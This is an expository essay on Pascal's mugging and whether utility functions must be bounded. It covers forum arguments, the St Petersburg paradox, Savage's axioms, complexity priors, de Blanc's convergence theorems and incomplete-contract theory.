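In a separate objection, wedrifid disputed jsteinhardt's description of bounded utility as the "way around" Pascal's mugging, saying there was nothing to get around. He argued that someone whose preferences favour paying the mugger should be delighted to pay, and that if their preferences don't favour paying, a function that does isn't their utility function. jsteinhardt agreed that the function only summarises preferences, so the two positions turned out to be close. wedrifid thought his own utility function was quite likely bounded, because of what he happened to want. He also maintained that someone could attach infinite utility to Australia winning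 the Ashes, a cricket series, and that this would be silly but not a mathematical mistake.

jsteinhardt came to accept that unbounded utility functions are not wrong in themselves, and narrowed the claim to one about people. Most of those who profess unbounded utility, he suspected, would have refused the trades it implies before they read about expected utility theory, so it can't describe what they want. wedrifid more or less agreed. This is an empirical claim about what people would choose, and the thread offered no evidence for it beyond the participants' sense of themselves.

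A bound on disutility also has implications that people may dislike, which komponisto grouped under "scope insensitivity". Suppose no disutility exceeds B, and some catastrophe has a disutility of 0.6 × B. Any worse outcome can be at most 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as bad. Someone with this bound must therefore prefer a 50% chance of any worse outcome to the certainty of the catastrophe, even if the worse outcome is the same catastrophe repeated on a trillion planets. With a bound of 5 × 10^100, this would still happen, but only for outcomes far beyond anything in human experience.

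### The case of 10^-1000

The dispute between jsteinhardt and komponisto became sharpest over a case that allows for evidence. komponisto had proposed that disutility should grow no faster than the reciprocal of an outcome's prior probability, that is, its probability before any evidence comes in. jsteinhardt therefore chose an X with a prior of 10^-1000 and a disutility of 10^750, which satisfies the proposal easily. At the prior probability, the expected disutility is

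10^-1000 × 10^750 = 10^-250

so nobody should pay a cent to avoid it. Then some evidence arrives that raises the probability of X to 10^-500, and the expected disutility becomes

10^-500 × 10^750 = 10^250

This is about 10^243 times the disutility of a death valued at $10 million. A person with these utilities should give up everything they have to remove a chance of only 10^-500.

jsteinhardt found this absurd and komponisto did not. komponisto's first defence was that a mugger who managed to raise a probability by a factor of 10^500 would have earned the money. jsteinhardt replied that the mugger needn't do the work, since the universe might supply most of the evidence, and that the factor amounts to "just 1661 bits". (One bit of evidence doubles the odds on a hypothesis, and 1,661 doublings multiply them by about 10^500.) By that standard, komponisto pointed out, a probability of 10^-500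 is itself just 1,661 bits away from even odds. Anyone who regards the first step as small ought to regard the second as small too, and by then X is as likely as not.

Both were right about the arithmetic, but 1,661 bits of evidence are much harder to get than 1,661 bits of text. Suppose a stranger tries to prove that they can bring about X by correctly calling 1,661 coin tosses. The chance of doing this by luck is about 10^-500, so the calls would be enough evidence if luck were the only other explanation. But the stranger might also have rigged the coin. If there is a 1-in-10^12 chance of that, the correct calls are at most about 10^12 times as likely if the stranger has the power as if they don't. The probability of X then rises only from 10^-1000 to about 10^-988, and its expected disutility is still a negligible 10^-238. To raise the probability anywhere near 10^-500, one would have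 to rule out every trick, error and delusion with more confidence than anyone has about anything. The case is coherent, but a real person is very unlikely to face it.

A refusal to pay helps locate the disagreement between jsteinhardt and komponisto. Both accepted that one should pay if D(X) is 10^750. jsteinhardt was sure that he would refuse at 10^-500 and inferred that no outcome has a disutility of 10^750. komponisto was unsure whether such outcomes exist, because he didn't know what his values would look like if a far greater intelligence worked out their implications on a galactic scale. He wanted a better argument than another person's failure to imagine anything so bad, and jsteinhardt conceded this was fair.

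Russell and Isaacs, like komponisto, give such intuitions little weight. They agree that paying a lot for a tiny chance of something huge seems counterintuitive, but they distrust that reaction because people's judgments about very large quantities are subject to well-known biases. This weakens the case for jsteinhardt's premise but gives no reason to think it false.

### What the axioms require

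One might hope to settle the question by asking whether rational preferences have to be bounded. The answer depends on which gambles the axioms cover, and the standard example is a game from the eighteenth century. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. The expected winnings are

1/2 × $2 + 1/4 × $4 + 1/8 × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

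which exceeds any finite amount. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes, the player has a 3/4 chance of winning no more than $4, and it seems absurd to pay millions for a ticket.

Daniel Bernoulli's solution was that extra money adds less and less utility. With logarithmic utility, and ignoring the player's other wealth, the game is worth only $4. But raising the prizes to $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on restores the paradox, because each prize is the square of the one before and so has twice the utility. Prizes can be raised in a similar way for any utility function without an upper limit. *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox* lists several economists, including Karl Menger in 1934 and Paul Samuelson in 1977, who required utility to be bounded as well, which keeps the expected utility of these larger games finite.

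Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't require utility to be bounded if each lottery has finitely many outcomes. A probability-weighted average of finitely many finite utilities is always finite, and the restriction excludes the St Petersburg game, which has infinitely many possible prizes. The gambles in the boundedness argument also have finitely many outcomes. An expected-utility maximiser with unbounded utility can therefore satisfy the theorem's axioms and pay five dollars to avoid a 10^-100 chance of X, a 10^-500 chance or any other positive chance, provided X is bad enough.

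The statistician Leonard Savage's axioms, published in 1954, cover much more. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences between *acts*, which assign an outcome to every possible state of the world. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that his first six axioms are enough to produce a utility function for acts with finitely many outcomes. The seventh extends the theory to all other acts. It implies that one act is at least as bad as another if it is at least as bad as every outcome the other could yield. In 1970 Peter Fishburn proved that the seven axioms together imply bounded utility.

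The proof is easiest to follow with a St Petersburg game played for losses. Suppose disutilities have no limit. Then we can choose a sequence of outcomes, each worse than the last, with D(X1) at least 2 dollar units, D(X2) at least 4, D(X3) at least 8, and so on. Let act f give the person X1 if the first heads comes on the first toss, X2 if it comes on the second, and so on. Every possible toss contributes at least one dollar unit to the expected disutility, so f is worse than any outcome, including those it could yield.

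Let act g be the same as f, except that heads on the first toss leads to X2 instead of X1. By the same reasoning, g is worse than any single outcome. Each act is therefore worse than everything the other could yield, so the seventh axiom implies that each is at least as bad as the other, and the person must be indifferent between them. But g is worse than f if the first toss lands heads and identical otherwise, so by another of Savage's axioms the person must prefer f. This contradiction means that disutilities have a limit. A parallel argument with prizes shows that gains have a limit too.

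*Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) traces the result to two features of Savage's theory. There are infinitely many separate events with positive probability, and every assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act about which the person must have a preference. The second is more questionable. The LessWrong post *Utility need not be bounded* proposes revising the axioms so that some infinite games have no utility, much as some functions have no integral. It also warns that choosing Savage's axioms because they imply a bound, then citing them as evidence for one, would be circular. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics"* (1993) had already extended Savage's approach to unbounded utility, using an extra condition on preferences to pick out the acts whose expected utility is well defined.

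Russell and Isaacs offer a better reason for wanting some limit, because they show that people without one choose badly. Their character Lin values money linearly and holds a ticket for the St Petersburg game. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate but identical game, and to add $100. The round trip costs only $50, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had won, so going and then refusing to swap was sure to leave her worse off than staying at home.

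To exclude such preferences, Russell and Isaacs propose that there should be no infinite series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, measured from a fixed baseline. This rules out finite but unbounded utilities but allows infinite ones, so Maggie satisfies it despite her infinite preference for the aquarium. The requirement therefore supports Aumann's conclusion only as far as Lehmann's reply allows.

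Someone who accepts all of Savage's axioms could still have a bound at any height. A person whose disutilities go up to 10^1000 dollar units can satisfy all seven axioms and still pay five dollars to remove a 10^-500 chance of X. The axioms guarantee that anyone who satisfies them will refuse to pay five dollars when the probability is low enough, whatever the outcome, but that probability depends on the person's preferences and could be 10^-9, 10^-100 or lower than 10^-1000.

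## Would an outcome with so large a utility be too complicated to write down?

komponisto wanted to refuse the mugger without putting a fixed limit on disutility. His proposal in *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* lets outcomes be as bad as one likes, provided that worse outcomes take longer to describe. An outcome with a disutility of 5 × 10^500 dollar units might then exist and yet be too complicated for anyone to write down. That would explain why nobody in the discussion could give an example.

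### Complexity and prior probability

The proposal measures descriptions by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. A million zeros have a very low complexity, because one line of code can print them. A record of a million coin tosses nearly always has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are 2^1,000,000 possible records and too few much shorter programs to produce more than a small share of them.

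The definition ignores how long a program runs and how much memory it needs, so 3↑↑↑↑3, the number in the mugger's threat, counts as simple. About 100 characters of ordinary code, or 800 bits, can define Knuth's arrows and apply them to two threes, although no real computer could finish the calculation. An anonymous commenter in the thread noted that a number N needs at most about log2 N bits, its length in binary, but that some numbers need far fewer. For example, 5 × 10^500 is 1,664 binary digits long, but "5e500" is only five characters.

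K depends somewhat on the programming language. *Information vs Dimension* (2024) states the invariance theorem, a standard result that switching from any other language to a universal one adds at most a constant to the length of the shortest program. The constant is the same for every object and is roughly the length of a translator between the two languages.

A *complexity prior* gives each object a probability of about 2^-K before any evidence. To keep the probabilities from adding up to more than 1, the definition of K allows only programs that mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. At 800 bits, 3↑↑↑↑3 gets a prior of about 10^-241, but the product of 3↑↑↑↑3 and this prior is still enormous. Yudkowsky pointed out this mismatch between size and probability in *Pascal's Mugging*.

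### The linear condition

komponisto's answer was to separate the number from the outcome. The phrase "3↑↑↑↑3 units of disutility" is short, but he thought that a world containing that much disutility would have to be vastly more complex than the number. The phrase seems simple, in his view, only because it leaves out whatever would make the world so bad. He also held that a utility function applies to detailed descriptions of the world and not to the words people use about it, so a mugger who mentions an enormous disutility does almost nothing to make one likely. In a later comment he stated the condition more exactly: for large N, a scenario with utility N has a complexity of at least N.

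Complexity is necessary for an outcome to be terrible, but not sufficient. Specifying the positions of all the air molecules in a room takes an enormous number of bits, but people don't care how the molecules are arranged.

To meet ata's objection that utilities and bits have no common unit, JGWeissman added a conversion rate α:

D(X) ≤ α × K(X)

We can call this the *linear condition*, where α is a number of dollar units per bit. If α is 1, a death worth 10 million dollar units needs a description of at least 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes. A description down to the level of molecules can easily be that long. An outcome with a disutility of 5 × 10^500 needs at least 5 × 10^500 bits.

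The observable universe is far too small to hold such a description. Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated that its matter and energy can register about 10^90 bits, based on the entropy there would be if all the matter turned into radiation. Including gravity raises the limit to about 10^120 bits, though Lloyd warned that a proper calculation must wait for a quantum theory of gravity. *Modave Lecture Notes on de Sitter Space & Holography* (2023) and *The Observer World* (2026) give figures nearer 10^122. Even with these larger figures, the description would fill more than 10^378 observable universes. A different α would help only if it were around 10^378 dollar units per bit.

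If the observable universe can register at most 10^122 bits, the linear condition implies that X is too complicated to be any possible state of that universe, which is a stronger claim than that X is too complicated to write down. About 10^122 bits are enough to specify any of those states, so none is complex enough to have a disutility of 5 × 10^500. X would have to involve something far larger, such as the world outside the simulation that Yudkowsky's mugger claims to draw on. Someone who accepts the linear condition and is certain that nothing larger exists therefore has a bounded utility function.

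jsteinhardt asked komponisto to name anything bad enough to be worth the five dollars. The anonymous commenter who wrote out the "revealed preference" inequality replied that, for the kind of utility function komponisto had in mind, any example would be too complicated for him to write down. If so, people would fail to produce an example whether or not such outcomes existed, so their failure is not evidence either way.

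### The exponential condition

In the dispute over the 10^-1000 case, the limit on disutility was instead the reciprocal of the prior. This was jsteinhardt's reading of the proposal, and komponisto accepted it. With a complexity prior of 2^-K, it gives

D(X) ≤ 2^K(X)

which is a much weaker requirement, and which we can call the *exponential condition*. (It also needs a conversion rate, here set to 1.) To find the least complexity that it allows for a given disutility, take the logarithm to base 2. The table compares the two conditions.

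| Disutility in dollar units | Least K, linear condition with α = 1 | Least K, exponential condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10^7 (one death) | 10^7 bits | 23 bits |
| 5 × 10^30 (Scott Alexander's price for the universe) | 5 × 10^30 bits | 102 bits |
| 5 × 10^500 | 5 × 10^500 bits | 1,663 bits |
| 10^750 | 10^750 bits | 2,491 bits |

Text that uses only 26 letters and a space can carry up to 4.75 bits per character, so 1,663 bits would fit into about 350 characters, or some 60 words. Under the exponential condition, an outcome with a disutility of 5 × 10^500 could have a description of that length, and one could reasonably ask komponisto to write it down. The claim that X is too complicated to write down therefore depends on the linear condition.

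The figure of 1,663 bits is less definite than it looks, because the invariance theorem fixes description lengths only up to a constant that depends on the choice of programming language. A change of language that adds 1,000 bits to every description is negligible compared with 5 × 10^500 bits, but it changes a prior by a factor of 10^301. The exponential condition therefore can't be applied precisely to outcomes of this size until a language is agreed on.

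komponisto seems to have moved between the two conditions without remarking on it. In the 10^-1000 case, where X has a disutility of 10^750, the prior corresponds to a complexity of about 3,322 bits, more than the 2,491 that the exponential condition requires. With α at 1, the linear condition would have limited the disutility to 3,322 dollar units, and komponisto could have rejected the case at the outset.

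The linear condition also protects far better against muggers. It limits the disutility of an outcome with a complexity of 1,663 bits to 1,663 dollar units, so paying five dollars to avoid that outcome is worthwhile only if its probability is at least about 1 in 330. Under the exponential condition, the disutility can be 2^1,663 dollar units, which gives an expected disutility of one dollar unit even at the prior probability of 2^-1,663. A stranger who made the outcome only ten times as likely could then justify a demand for five dollars.

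### Large numbers of identical things

The most obvious objection to either condition is that some very large quantities of good or harm are easy to describe. jimrandomh gave the example of Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and doesn't care whether they differ from one another. Manfred at first thought that describing N paperclips would take about log2 N bits, so Clippy's utility could still grow slowly with the number of paperclips. The anonymous commenter pointed out that describing 3↑↑↑3 paperclips takes only a description of a paperclip and a short program that computes the number, and Manfred agreed.

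komponisto could accept it too, because his claim was about human values. JGWeissman had said that if our real utility function broke the rule, he wouldn't want to change the function to fit. komponisto replied that ours doesn't break it, since people are not inclined to give in to the mugger. This is the same kind of inference as jsteinhardt's argument for a bound, from a refusal to the shape of a utility function, and the refusal alone can't tell us which of the two shapes is right.

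Wei Dai, another commenter, tested whether the rule fits human values. Suppose a simulation contains 3↑↑↑↑3 identical copies of a utopian planet and as many copies of a slightly worse planet. Pressing a button turns a random number of the utopian planets into the worse kind. That number has 10^100 digits, which adds more than 10^100 bits to the complexity of the simulated world. Wei Dai asked how much komponisto would pay to press the button or to stop someone pressing it. If disutility simply increased with complexity, the randomness of the number would matter enormously, though it seems to have nothing to do with how bad the change is.

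komponisto answered that complexity only limits utility, and that utility still moves in the natural direction. Downgrading a random number of planets with 10^100 digits is less bad than downgrading 3↑↑↑3 of them, because 3↑↑↑3 is much larger, even though the random number is far more complex.

The reply is consistent, but it has a serious drawback, which is that identical harms hardly add up. Downgrading 3↑↑↑3 planets takes only about 800 bits more to describe than downgrading one, so the linear condition allows at most about 800 × α more disutility for the 3↑↑↑3 planets than for one. Since downgrading fewer planets can't be worse, the same limit covers every smaller number, from a thousand planets to a number with 10^100 digits.

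Michael Vassar's suggestion relied on the victims being distinct, but distinct victims don't guarantee a complex outcome. A short program can run through every planet with a million-bit description and so produce up to 2^1,000,000 different planets, and because they differ, the harms on them might seem to add up. The program can be short because a complete set is often simpler to describe than most of its members.

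gwern worried that a mugger might split one huge threat into a billion small ones, each simple enough to be fairly likely. jimrandomh thought that a single statement combining the small threats would then break the rule. If the threats are alike, their combination is as easy to describe as "a billion of these", and the linear condition gives it a low limit. So the condition stops this trick as well, by the same refusal to count identical harms.

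### A program that searches for bad outcomes

Wei Dai's first objection was more general. If you would rate some scenario at minus 3↑↑↑↑3, a program can find such a scenario. The program contains a description of your brain, goes through all possible scenarios in order, works out how your brain would rate each, and outputs the first one rated minus 3↑↑↑↑3. Its length is about K(your brain) + K(3↑↑↑↑3). Even if a full description of your brain takes 10^20 bits, the scenario's prior is at least about 2^-(10^20), which is far too large to offset a disutility of 3↑↑↑↑3.

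Another commenter stated the result for any computable function. Let C be a function that assigns a number to every possible outcome x, and suppose that some program can calculate C(x) for any x and always finishes. Let N be a number that C exceeds for at least one outcome. Then, under the complexity prior,

P(C(x) > N) ≥ 2^-(K(C) + K(N) + c)

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on C or N. The proof is to write the program:

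1. Include the shortest program for C, which takes K(C) bits, and the shortest program for N, which takes K(N) bits.
2. Add fixed instructions, c bits long, to go through all outcomes in order, calculate C for each, and stop at the first one where it exceeds N.
3. Output that outcome.

The search must end, because C exceeds N for some outcome and each calculation finishes. The outcome it finds therefore has a complexity of at most K(C) + K(N) + c, and a prior of at least 2^−(K(C) + K(N) + c). The total probability of all outcomes for which C exceeds N is at least this large, since the outcome found is one of them.

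Now let C be a person's disutility function and N be 5 × 10^500. If the function takes 10^20 bits to specify and some outcome has a disutility above N, then at least one such outcome has a complexity of little more than 10^20 bits. The linear condition would require a complexity of at least 5 × 10^500, so this person violates it. The description would have fitted on the world's computers in 2001, which Lloyd estimated, erring on the high side, could hold 10^21 bits in total. It would specify X precisely without showing anyone what X is like, just as "3↑↑↑↑3" does for a number. Whether people can value an outcome they know only in this way is a separate question.

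The exponential condition holds at 5 × 10^500, because 2^(10^20) is far greater. But it eventually fails if disutility is computable and unbounded, because N can be a number such as 3↑↑↑↑3, which is simple to describe but much larger than 2^K(C). Keeping either condition for all outcomes therefore requires disutility to be bounded or uncomputable.

komponisto chose the second option. If a brain assigned utility according to Kolmogorov complexity, he replied, no program could compute the brain's ratings, because no program can compute K. Wei Dai agreed that this defeated the argument, and it was then that he turned to the planets.

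The search program shows why K is uncomputable. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could calculate the complexity of any string. With a little more code, it could search for the first string with a complexity above a million bits and output it. But no program shorter than a million bits can output that string, and this one would be not much longer than 10,000 bits. This is a contradiction, so no such program can exist. One can only find upper limits on K, by discovering shorter programs that output the string. A person whose disutility tracked complexity might learn that an outcome was less complex, and so less bad, than they had thought, but no general method could confirm that it was as bad as it seemed.

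It is doubtful whether a person could have disutilities like that. komponisto thought that his present brain probably didn't rate anything at minus 3↑↑↑↑3, and that only some more complex enhancement of it might. But if the enhanced brain produces its ratings by a calculation that finishes, those ratings are computable and the search applies to them too. The search would fail to cover his values only if no finite calculation could determine them. In his defence, he noted that the complexity prior is uncomputable for the same reason, so anybody who uses it to state the mugging problem has already accepted one uncomputable quantity.

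### Expected utilities that don't converge

The search theorem has a further consequence. If a disutility exceeds N with a certain probability, the expected disutility is at least N times that probability:

E(D) ≥ N × 2^-(K(D) + K(N) + c)

Suppose D is computable and unbounded, and let N take the values 2, 2^2, 2^(2^2) and so on. A program can describe the hundredth number in this sequence using only the rule and the number 100, so K(N) grows very slowly while N grows extremely fast. The right-hand side therefore grows without bound, and the expected disutility is infinite.

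Peter de Blanc, a mathematician, had already proved a stronger result. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considered an agent facing an unknown environment, which he modelled as a function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent chooses an input and cares about the output. He made three assumptions:

- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the finite set of inputs and outputs it has seen.
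- Each of these functions has a positive probability, and a computable formula gives a positive lower limit on that probability.
- The size of the utility is always at least that of some computable function that has no limit.

The expected utility of any untried input is then a sum that does not converge. The proof uses the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for the chosen input, a relative of the *busy beaver* numbers. This largest output exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many n. The reciprocals of the lower limits on probability form a computable function, so infinitely many terms of the sum have a size of at least 1. Bounded utilities always have finite expectations, so a computable utility function has convergent expectations if and only if it is bounded.

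The theorem covers any prior, not just a complexity prior, that gives every computable hypothesis a nonzero probability, provided that these probabilities don't shrink faster than every computable function. Finite evidence can't remove the problem, since infinitely many hypotheses will still fit whatever the agent has seen.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, and whose utility depends on its endless sequence of perceptions. This time the utility has to be "computably unbounded", which means that a program can compute a guaranteed minimum utility for some sequences from their finite beginnings, and that these minimums have no upper limit. The expected utility of any policy is then either plus infinity or undefined. If disutilities are computably unbounded instead, it is minus infinity or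 undefined, and if both are, it is undefined. De Blanc thought his most questionable assumption was that utility depends only on perceptions, which is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves.

These theorems undermine the five-dollar inference for anyone who meets their assumptions. If paying and keeping the money both have an expected utility of minus infinity, or if neither has an expected utility at all, then expected utility doesn't rank one above the other, and the payment implies no lower bound. The calculation works only if the person's other prospects have a finite expected utility or are exactly the same whether they pay or not. In the puzzle we can stipulate that they are the same, but a real payment might have all kinds of remote effects.

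De Blanc listed four ways out: a utility function that doesn't depend only on perceptions, an uncomputable one, a smaller set of hypotheses, or a bounded utility function. He suggested that the last might be the simplest. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) developed the theory in roughly that direction in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward using a complexity prior over environments. They replace the reward with a utility function of the agent's history, and prove that if this function is continuous, some policy has the highest expected utility.

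Continuity means that a long enough beginning of a history fixes its utility as closely as one likes. The agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, so every continuous utility function is bounded. Suppose, for example, that a history's utility is the number of steps before a bell first rings, or 0 if it never rings. The later the bell rings, the longer the history matches the one in which it never rings, so continuity would require the utilities to approach 0. They rise without limit instead, so this unbounded function isn't continuous. Wyeth and Hutter's result therefore doesn't conflict with de Blanc's.

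Their paper also shows that a bound isn't enough to guarantee a best choice. Suppose an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and nothing if it never does. Its utility can't exceed 1, yet it has no best policy, because waiting one more step is always better but waiting forever earns nothing. A second complication is that some hypotheses in a complexity prior stop making predictions partway through a history. One can treat this as a chance that the agent dies, or as complete ignorance about what follows. Wyeth and Hutter develop the second reading with a method that assumes the worst continuation, though they say ignorance alone doesn't justify such pessimism.

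### Utility equal to complexity

De Blanc suggested, as an example of an uncomputable utility function, one equal to the Kolmogorov complexity of what the agent perceives. He stated without proof that this function is unbounded but gives every policy a finite expected utility. If he is right, komponisto's linear condition would do more than stop individual muggings. If applied to gains as well as disutilities, it would make all expected utilities finite, because no outcome could be more than α × K better or worse than the present.

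Whether the remark is true depends on the prior. The example de Blanc had given earlier in the paper lists all programs in order and gives program number i a weight of 2^-i. The output of program i has a complexity of at most about 2 × log2 i bits plus a constant, since the number i is enough to identify it. The expected complexity is therefore at most a multiple of

1/2 × (2 × log2 1 + c) + 1/4 × (2 × log2 2 + c) + 1/8 × (2 × log2 3 + c) + …

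which is finite because the weights halve at every step while the logarithms barely grow. More generally, *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves that for any computable distribution the expected complexity is at least the entropy, and exceeds it by at most the complexity of the distribution plus a constant. The entropy of the weights 2^-i is only 2 bits.

The answer is different if outcomes have a complexity prior of 2^-K, where K is an outcome's complexity, and disutility equals K. The expected disutility is then infinite. Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, proved that such a prior has infinite entropy. Entropy is the average of −log2 of the probability, so for this prior the entropy is the average of K, which is the expected disutility.

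The sum of K × 2^-K over all strings is infinite. If it were some finite number d, dividing each term by d would give a new set of weights adding up to 1. One can approximate these weights from below by finding ever shorter programs for each string. For any such set of weights, the complexity prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of its weight in the set. Each new weight is K/d times the prior's weight, so K/d could never exceed some constant, which is impossible because K has no upper limit.

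The two results apply to different priors, and de Blanc's assumptions allow both. We can construct a case where his remark fails using environments that show the agent a finite message, mark its end, and then go blank, with one environment for every string. Under a complexity prior, the environment for a string of complexity K has weight about 2^-K, and what the agent sees has complexity about K, so by Tadaki's theorem these environments alone make the expected utility infinite.

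The weights 2^-i avoid this result because they fall extremely fast as programs get longer. A 20-bit program is about the millionth in the list, so its weight is about 2^-1,000,000, whereas a complexity prior would give it at least about 2^-20. An agent with these weights would give almost any hypothesis that takes a sentence to state a probability far below 10^-500.

komponisto's proposal, however, uses the complexity prior, and with that prior the linear condition doesn't ensure finite expectations. Making the condition stricter hardly helps. Tadaki proved that the sum still diverges if we replace K with the logarithm of K, the logarithm of that, or practically any other computable function of K that increases without limit. Disutilities that grew with complexity at even these rates would be far too small to tempt anyone to pay a mugger for a single improbable outcome, but added up over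 all outcomes they would still have an infinite expectation.

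## Can people value an outcome that nobody can describe?

A person would know only that the outcome found by Wei Dai's search program has a badness, by their own standards, of at least a certain number. Observers more often describe an outcome in some detail, as a doctor describes an injury, or use a label such as "the worst thing that could happen". The choice matters because observers can infer how bad an outcome is from a payment only if the person paying has some other way of knowing what they are paying to avoid.

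### Outcomes defined by their utility

In Nick Tarleton's version of the mugging, which komponisto quotes in *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, the mugger threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 units of disutility without saying what would produce them.

Nobody could measure a disutility this way. Suppose an observer tells the cyclist, "There is a 1-in-100 chance of an event that is exactly 200 dollar units worse for you than your present situation. What would you pay to avoid it?" A consistent cyclist must say about two dollars, because being 200 dollar units worse *means* being worth about two dollars to avoid at that probability. The observer therefore learns nothing about the event. If the cyclist offers only one dollar, the event is still 200 units worse, because the observer defined it that way. The cyclist must have misunderstood the question, doubted the 1-in-100 chance, or failed to maximise expected utility.

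We can't infer from a payment that a person assigns an outcome 3↑↑↑↑3 units of disutility, because the mugger supplied that number. Nor can we infer from a refusal that the true number is smaller. There may also be no such outcome. If a person's disutilities have a limit below 3↑↑↑↑3 units, nothing that could happen to them would be that bad, just as nothing can have a temperature of minus 500 degrees Celsius.

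Tarleton's wording is still useful for asking what somebody should do under expected utility theory if they have such a utility function and believe the threat has some chance of being real. For that purpose, one may assume any number. jsteinhardt likewise assumes an X with a disutility of 10^750. It follows from the definition of D(X) that one should pay to avoid such an X, but this is not evidence that anything is that bad.

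The inference from five dollars to 5 × 10^500 is circular if the payer's only reason for paying is that someone has told them X is that bad. Otherwise it isn't, because the number is derived from the payment. Calling X "the worst thing that could happen" avoids the circularity by ranking it below all other outcomes without saying how far below, so a payment could still be informative. But the payer has to decide what the label covers, and it isn't obvious that they can do so well enough to put a price on the outcome.

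### Contracts about payoffs

Research on contracts gives a reason to think that people can value an outcome without describing it. Companies often agree to trade things that don't exist yet and that neither side can describe, such as the product of a research project. Many economists thought this difficulty explained the gaps in real contracts. *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) argues that the explanation doesn't work if the parties are as rational as the theory usually assumes. Such parties can write a contract about their possible gains and losses, which are all they ultimately care about, and fill in the physical details once they know them.

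Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, gives a simple example. A producer will spend money on research, which determines how much a good is worth to a buyer. The buyer will spend money on developing a component, which determines how much the good costs to make. Both will eventually know the value and the cost, but a court can't check either figure. At the start, nobody can describe the good or the component. The two sign a contract with these steps, to be carried out when the good is ready to be made:

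1. The producer announces the cost and the buyer announces the value.
2. The producer may challenge the buyer's figure. The buyer must then pay a fine and choose between two trades that the producer proposes. The producer has to design them so that a buyer who had told the truth would prefer the first.
3. If the buyer chooses the second trade, this exposes the lie and the trade goes ahead. If the buyer chooses the first, it goes ahead instead, and the producer pays a fine twice as large for a false challenge.
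4. If the producer doesn't challenge, the buyer may challenge the producer's figure under the same rules.
5. If nobody challenges, the producer delivers the good, and the buyer pays the announced value plus the announced cost plus a constant that they agreed at the start.

Suppose the buyer values the good at $100 but announces $60 to lower the price. The producer can offer a choice between no trade and the good for $80. Someone who valued the good at $60 would prefer no trade, but this buyer gains $20 by taking the good, which reveals the lie. If the buyer had announced $100, their choice between any two trades would have matched the announcement. With large enough fines, both sides tell the truth.

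The price then gives both sides the right incentives. The producer receives the value plus the production cost plus the constant. After paying for production and research, the producer keeps the value plus the constant, minus the research spending, and so gets the full benefit of better research. The buyer bears the full production cost and so gains whatever the component saves. Each spends as much as they would have under a contract that described everything in advance.

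Maskin and Tirole's general version gives each possible future action a number in place of a description. The contract lists the payoffs for each number. Once the actions are known, one party matches the numbers to the actions, and the other may challenge the match. The parties must agree at the start on how likely each set of payoffs is, and both must learn the true situation later. The contract must also treat two situations alike if everyone's preferences in them differ only in the names of the actions.

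One of their examples, about insurance, shows how this last condition can fail. Two risk-averse people face a risk in which one will lose a sum and the other will gain it, with equal chances either way. Two actions will then be available, one that cancels the shift and one that doubles it. Beforehand, both people want a contract that always cancels the shift, but afterwards the loser will want to cancel it and the winner will want to double it. If they couldn't describe the actions in advance, the contract can refer to the actions only through what each person wants, for example as "the action the first person prefers". But that action cancels the shift if the first person loses and doubles it if the first person wins, so the contract can't insure them.

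The main objection to the mechanism is that people can renegotiate. The fine for a false challenge has to go to a third party, because otherwise the buyer could profit by making a justified challenge fail. But when the fine falls due, the producer and the buyer would both gain by cancelling the contract and sharing the money. If the buyer expects a share, lying may still be profitable. Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, answered Maskin and Tirole with a model meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. As Maskin describes that model, the parties can't promise not to renegotiate, and a mechanism leaves them no better off than having no contract.

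Maskin and Tirole replied that people could register a contract publicly and include a heavy penalty for making a second one. They also proposed replacing the fine with a bet. After a false challenge, a coin toss decides whether the producer pays the buyer a large sum or receives it. The buyer gains nothing on average, but a risk-averse producer dreads the bet, and the sum can be large enough to make it as bad as any fixed fine. (This assumes that losses of money can be bad without limit, so the proof doesn't cover people with bounded disutility, though Maskin and Tirole conjecture that small penalties would be enough.)

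A more basic assumption that matters for the five-dollar payment is that the producer and the buyer know how much the good might be worth and how likely each value is, even though they can't describe it. Homeowners are sometimes in a similar position. American property insurers once covered only losses from named causes, but Kunreuther and Pauly (2012), in *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance*, explain that policies gradually came to cover all causes except those they specifically excluded. Homeowners can value such a policy without listing everything that might destroy their house, because they know what it would be like to lose it.

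Maskin and Tirole's parties have to know their possible payoffs before they sign, but nobody knows how bad X would be, which is what the observer hopes to learn from the payment. Their mechanism also checks the announced value only after the good can be inspected, whereas the person paying five dollars never sees X. Maskin concedes that even in business it may be too much to expect people to foresee their payoffs. The theory therefore shows that somebody who already knows how bad X would be doesn't need to know what X is, but it doesn't show that anybody could know how bad X would be.

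### Bets on the unknown

People sometimes have to choose without even knowing the possible payoffs. In *Awareness of unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2017) developed a theory of a person who suspects that an action may have consequences she can't imagine. They aimed to infer her attitude to such consequences from her choices alone.

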